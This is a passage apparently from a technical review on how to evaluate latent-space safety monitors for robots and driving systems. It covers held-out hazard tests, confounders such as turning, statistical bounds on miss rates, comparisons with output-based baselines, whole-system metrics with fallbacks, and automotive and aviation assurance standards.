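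Mahato and Ren trained their monitor on runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. The rectangle cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. The monitor's AUROC of 0.972 was measured on the same kind of obstruction. When the image was shifted sideways or vertically, the same monitor reached only 0.689. A cruder score, based on the difference between the average features of failed and successful runs, fell only from 0.654 to 0.635. Most of the monitor's advantage over this score was specific to the hazard it had trained on.

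Even the lower figure may be too high, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. For future work, Mahato and Ren recommend separate tests on new starting positions, seeds, tasks and kinds of shift, with verified failure times.

They also changed the image's colours, but OpenVLA completed all 100 of those runs, so there were no failures to detect and the AUROC was undefined. A held-out condition tests a safety monitor only if it causes the harm that the monitor should prevent in at least some runs. Ideally other runs under the same condition are harmless, because a monitor that merely recognises the condition will then raise false alarms.

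The hazardous and acceptable cases should also be alike in other respects. Text length is a confounder for language models, and time is one for robots. The steps just before a failure may tend to come late in a run, so elapsed time alone could appear to predict failure. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their monitor may partly track the robot's progress through the task.

Driving has a similar confounder. Suppose a car spends 80% of its time going straight, with a 5% failure rate, and 20% turning, with a 40% failure rate. A monitor that only detects whether the car is turning has an AUROC of about 0.77 over all driving, because two thirds of the failures happen in turns but only 14% of the successes do. Among turns alone its AUROC is 0.5, because it can't predict which turns will fail. Comparing hazardous and acceptable cases within each manoeuvre would expose this weakness.

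### How many trials are enough

If the monitor catches every hazard in 300 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%, because a monitor with a 1% miss rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching them all. With no misses, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials. A single miss raises the number of trials needed for the 1% bound from about 300 to 473.

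Video frames from the same encounter count for much less. If each encounter supplies m frames whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n frames are worth about

n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

independent trials. Take 300 frames from ten encounters, with 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.9. They are worth about 11 trials, so a perfect result only shows that the miss rate is below about 24%. Counting encounters instead of frames avoids having to estimate the correlation.

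Kinds of hazard are even scarcer. Even if a monitor worked on seven kinds drawn at random from all possible kinds, it could fail on up to 35% of the rest. In practice nobody can draw kinds of hazard at random, so the test provides less assurance than this calculation suggests.

Natural data rarely provide enough trials. If one input in 10,000 is hazardous, a developer needs three million inputs to find 300 hazards, and many of those hazards will come from the same few events. Developers can stage or simulate hazards instead, but the bound then covers only real hazards that resemble the staged or simulated ones.

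### Comparing the monitor with simple baselines

A latent monitor could pass all these tests and still add nothing to the information the system already has. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested for this problem on two driving models. They used only training data to fit each monitor and set its threshold, and they kept related frames together when splitting the data.

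The first model, LaneSegNet, draws a map of nearby lanes from seven camera images. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than half a metre from the true ones. Advani and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on 4,439 frames. A density score measured how unusual the model's internal features were relative to the training data. It reached an AUROC of 0.729 using the model's bird's-eye view of the road. A supervised probe, a small network trained on labelled failures, reached 0.780 with internal features from the cameras and the bird's-eye view.

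The remaining monitor used no internal features. It received 167 numbers computed from the predicted map, such as the model's confidence, the curvature of the lanes and how consistent their widths were. It reached 0.825.

The second model, VAD, plans a car's path for the next three seconds. Here the probe used 512 internal planning features, while the baseline used 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. The table gives the AUROC for several definitions of failure.

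| Planning failure | Latent probe | Non-latent baseline | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m to one side of that path after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

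The probe's 0.868 is high, but it reflects only the marginal value of the latent features, which is how well they predict failure when the monitor has no other information. The case for monitoring the latent space also depends on their incremental value, which is how much they improve a monitor that already has the observable data. In terms of mutual information, with F for failure, Z for the latent features and O for the observable data, the marginal value is I(F; Z) and the incremental value is I(F; Z | O). For example, if a latent code records the car's speed and most failures happen at high speed, the code will predict failures well, but it will add nothing to a monitor that can already read the speedometer.

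Advani and colleagues tested whether the latent features improved the baseline by adding them to it and comparing both versions on the same frames. For map errors, the AUROC fell by 0.0135 (95% confidence interval −0.0347 to 0.0080). Averaged over five training runs, it rose by 0.0061 (−0.0158 to 0.0273). Neither change is distinguishable from zero. Combining the two monitors' final scores instead of their inputs added 0.0069, and that interval also includes zero. If the system rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, this combination would reduce the failure rate among the rest from 32.86% to 32.78%.

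In the comparison with VAD, the latent probe did no better than the baseline even on failures that depend on information the baseline lacks. The last two rows of the table show this for coming too close to a pedestrian and touching the road boundary, which depend on where the pedestrian and the boundary are. Most of the other failures are defined by the planned path, which the baseline can see, so a comparison on those alone might seem unfair.

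The probe would have appeared to beat a weaker baseline. When failure meant either a large average distance from the human driver's path or a new collision, the probe had an AUROC of 0.844. A baseline using the car's motion and the command scored 0.753, and one using the planned path and the command scored 0.815. The baseline beat the probe, at 0.900, only when Advani and colleagues combined the motion, command and planned path. Under the same definition of failure, density scores on VAD's camera and bird's-eye features reached 0.500 and 0.526, so unfamiliar features were almost useless for predicting bad plans.

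The audit also contains a real example of the turning confounder. The driving command alone predicted errors in the final direction with an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. On strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. The 0.910 in the table therefore comes largely from recognising turns.

The latent features may still contain useful information despite these results. LaneSegNet computes its map from its internal features, so the map can't contain more information about the scene than the complete features do. But the probes were small networks that received only compressed summaries of those features. A better probe might extract information that is missing from the map, and Advani and colleagues don't claim to have tried every kind of monitor.

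The two tasks have other limits. The map test scored only lanes that the model had matched to real ones, so it ignored missing and invented lanes and left out frames with no match. The planning tests were open-loop, meaning the car never drove the planned path and the planner never had to deal with the consequences. The test data also came from the same collections as the training data, and latent features might be more useful under an unfamiliar hazard. The audit did not test posterior width either. It does establish a test that any latent monitor should have to pass, which is whether adding the latent score to a good output-based monitor brings a measurable gain. If it doesn't, the latent score isn't worth the extra resources and complexity.

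### Measuring the whole system with its fallback

A safety system's failure rate depends on its fallback as well as on the monitor's miss rate. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of hazards, the fallback is available 90% of the time, and it prevents the accident in 95% of the cases where it is available. The system then prevents 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, of the accidents, so about 19% still happen even though the monitor misses only 5% of the hazards.

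*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures of a monitor's effect on the system. Dario and colleagues use a simplified form in which each measure is a share of all inputs. The safety gain is the share where the monitor rejects a wrong result, the residual hazard is the share where it accepts a wrong result, and the availability cost is the share where it rejects a correct one.

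The detector was wrong 20.2% of the time on the uncorrupted runway images. Dario and colleagues tested their two monitors together with a third, which checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the design limits.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Design limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
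| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected correct results on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the resulting availability is too low for safety-critical systems.

The three monitors together catch 48% of errors, but they reject 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would catch about 41% of errors. Saying that the system catches half of all errors would therefore be very misleading. The detector is still wrong on 18% of the images that the monitors accept, only slightly less than with no monitor. Of the individual monitors, only the one based on internal features clearly beats random rejection, catching 20% of errors while rejecting 11% of images. This comparison is partly unfair to the design-limit monitor, which is supposed to reject images outside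 the limits even when the detector handles them correctly.

These measures treat each image separately, so a full test also has to let the system act on its alarms over time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, recommends measuring detection delay from the start of the hazard, as judged by someone outside the system, to the first alert that the system can act on. It also recommends reporting failed handovers, unnecessary interventions, how often the fallback was available, how well the system performs when the same event recurs, and how much useful work it lost through caution.

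The monitor can fail too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted services and too many alerts among the causes. A robot whose monitor runs on a remote server therefore needs local protection that still works when the connection fails. Timing is also neglected. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the longest it could take, which is what matters for a braking deadline.

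Testing has to continue after deployment. Hodge and colleagues distinguish sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, from slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. A monitor that compares each input only with recent inputs may never detect a slow change, because the recent inputs have changed too.

Counting alarms provides a partial check. If a monitor normally raises 100 independent false alarms a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 10, so a day with 150 is a clear warning. A rise in the miss rate produces no such warning, because missed hazards trigger no alerts. Developers can look for such a rise by regularly replaying recorded hazards through the deployed monitor and investigating accidents and near misses that raised no alarm.

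Software updates can also invalidate earlier tests. *Towards Safe World Models* treats the deployed system as one versioned combination of model weights, stored data, planner, thresholds, controller and safety rules. A new model version can change the scale of the latent features while the old threshold stays in place. After each update, the developer should at least repeat the calibration, the response checks and the tests on recorded hazards, and confirm that problems fixed in earlier versions have not returned.

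### What assurance standards ask for

In safety engineering, test results become evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues describe how this works for learned components. Engineers trace each hazard to the components that could contribute to it and give every component its own safety requirements. Independent testers check these requirements before deployment, using data the developers did not train on. The safety case must stay valid throughout the system's life, so run-time monitors also check its assumptions. If a shift invalidates those assumptions, the developers may have to retrain both the model and the monitor and revise the safety case. Hodge and colleagues add that in critical uses, a low miss rate matters more than a high AUROC.

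The International Organization for Standardization's guidance for cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the main function, so a learned monitor falls within its scope. It addresses the design of metrics and thresholds, verification and validation, field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and renewed approval after retraining.

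ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't give developers an acceptable miss rate. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so each project has to build its own safety argument. The document also leaves hazard analysis to the safety engineering of the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this division. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, but according to the framework, existing standards do not provide this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

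ISO/PAS 8800 builds partly on ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the specification is incomplete or the system does not perform well enough. For example, a camera system may work as designed but fail to recognise an unusual obstacle. The standard gives guidance on design, verification, validation and activities during operation, including observing the system in use and resolving safety issues. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. Tests on accidental shifts likewise do not cover people who search for inputs that evade the monitor.

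ISO lists both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 as "to be revised", the latter since October 2025. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in both documents incomplete for language models in vehicles. Guidance for other industries is still being developed. The part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* that gives examples of application was a committee draft in April 2026.

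Aviation guidance is more relevant to latent uncertainty. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes monitoring of a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The paper presents established methods for the first two but describes a monitor for the third as missing. It proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features the model normally relies on are absent. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. A latent monitor could fill a recognised gap, but its developer would still have to provide evidence that it works.
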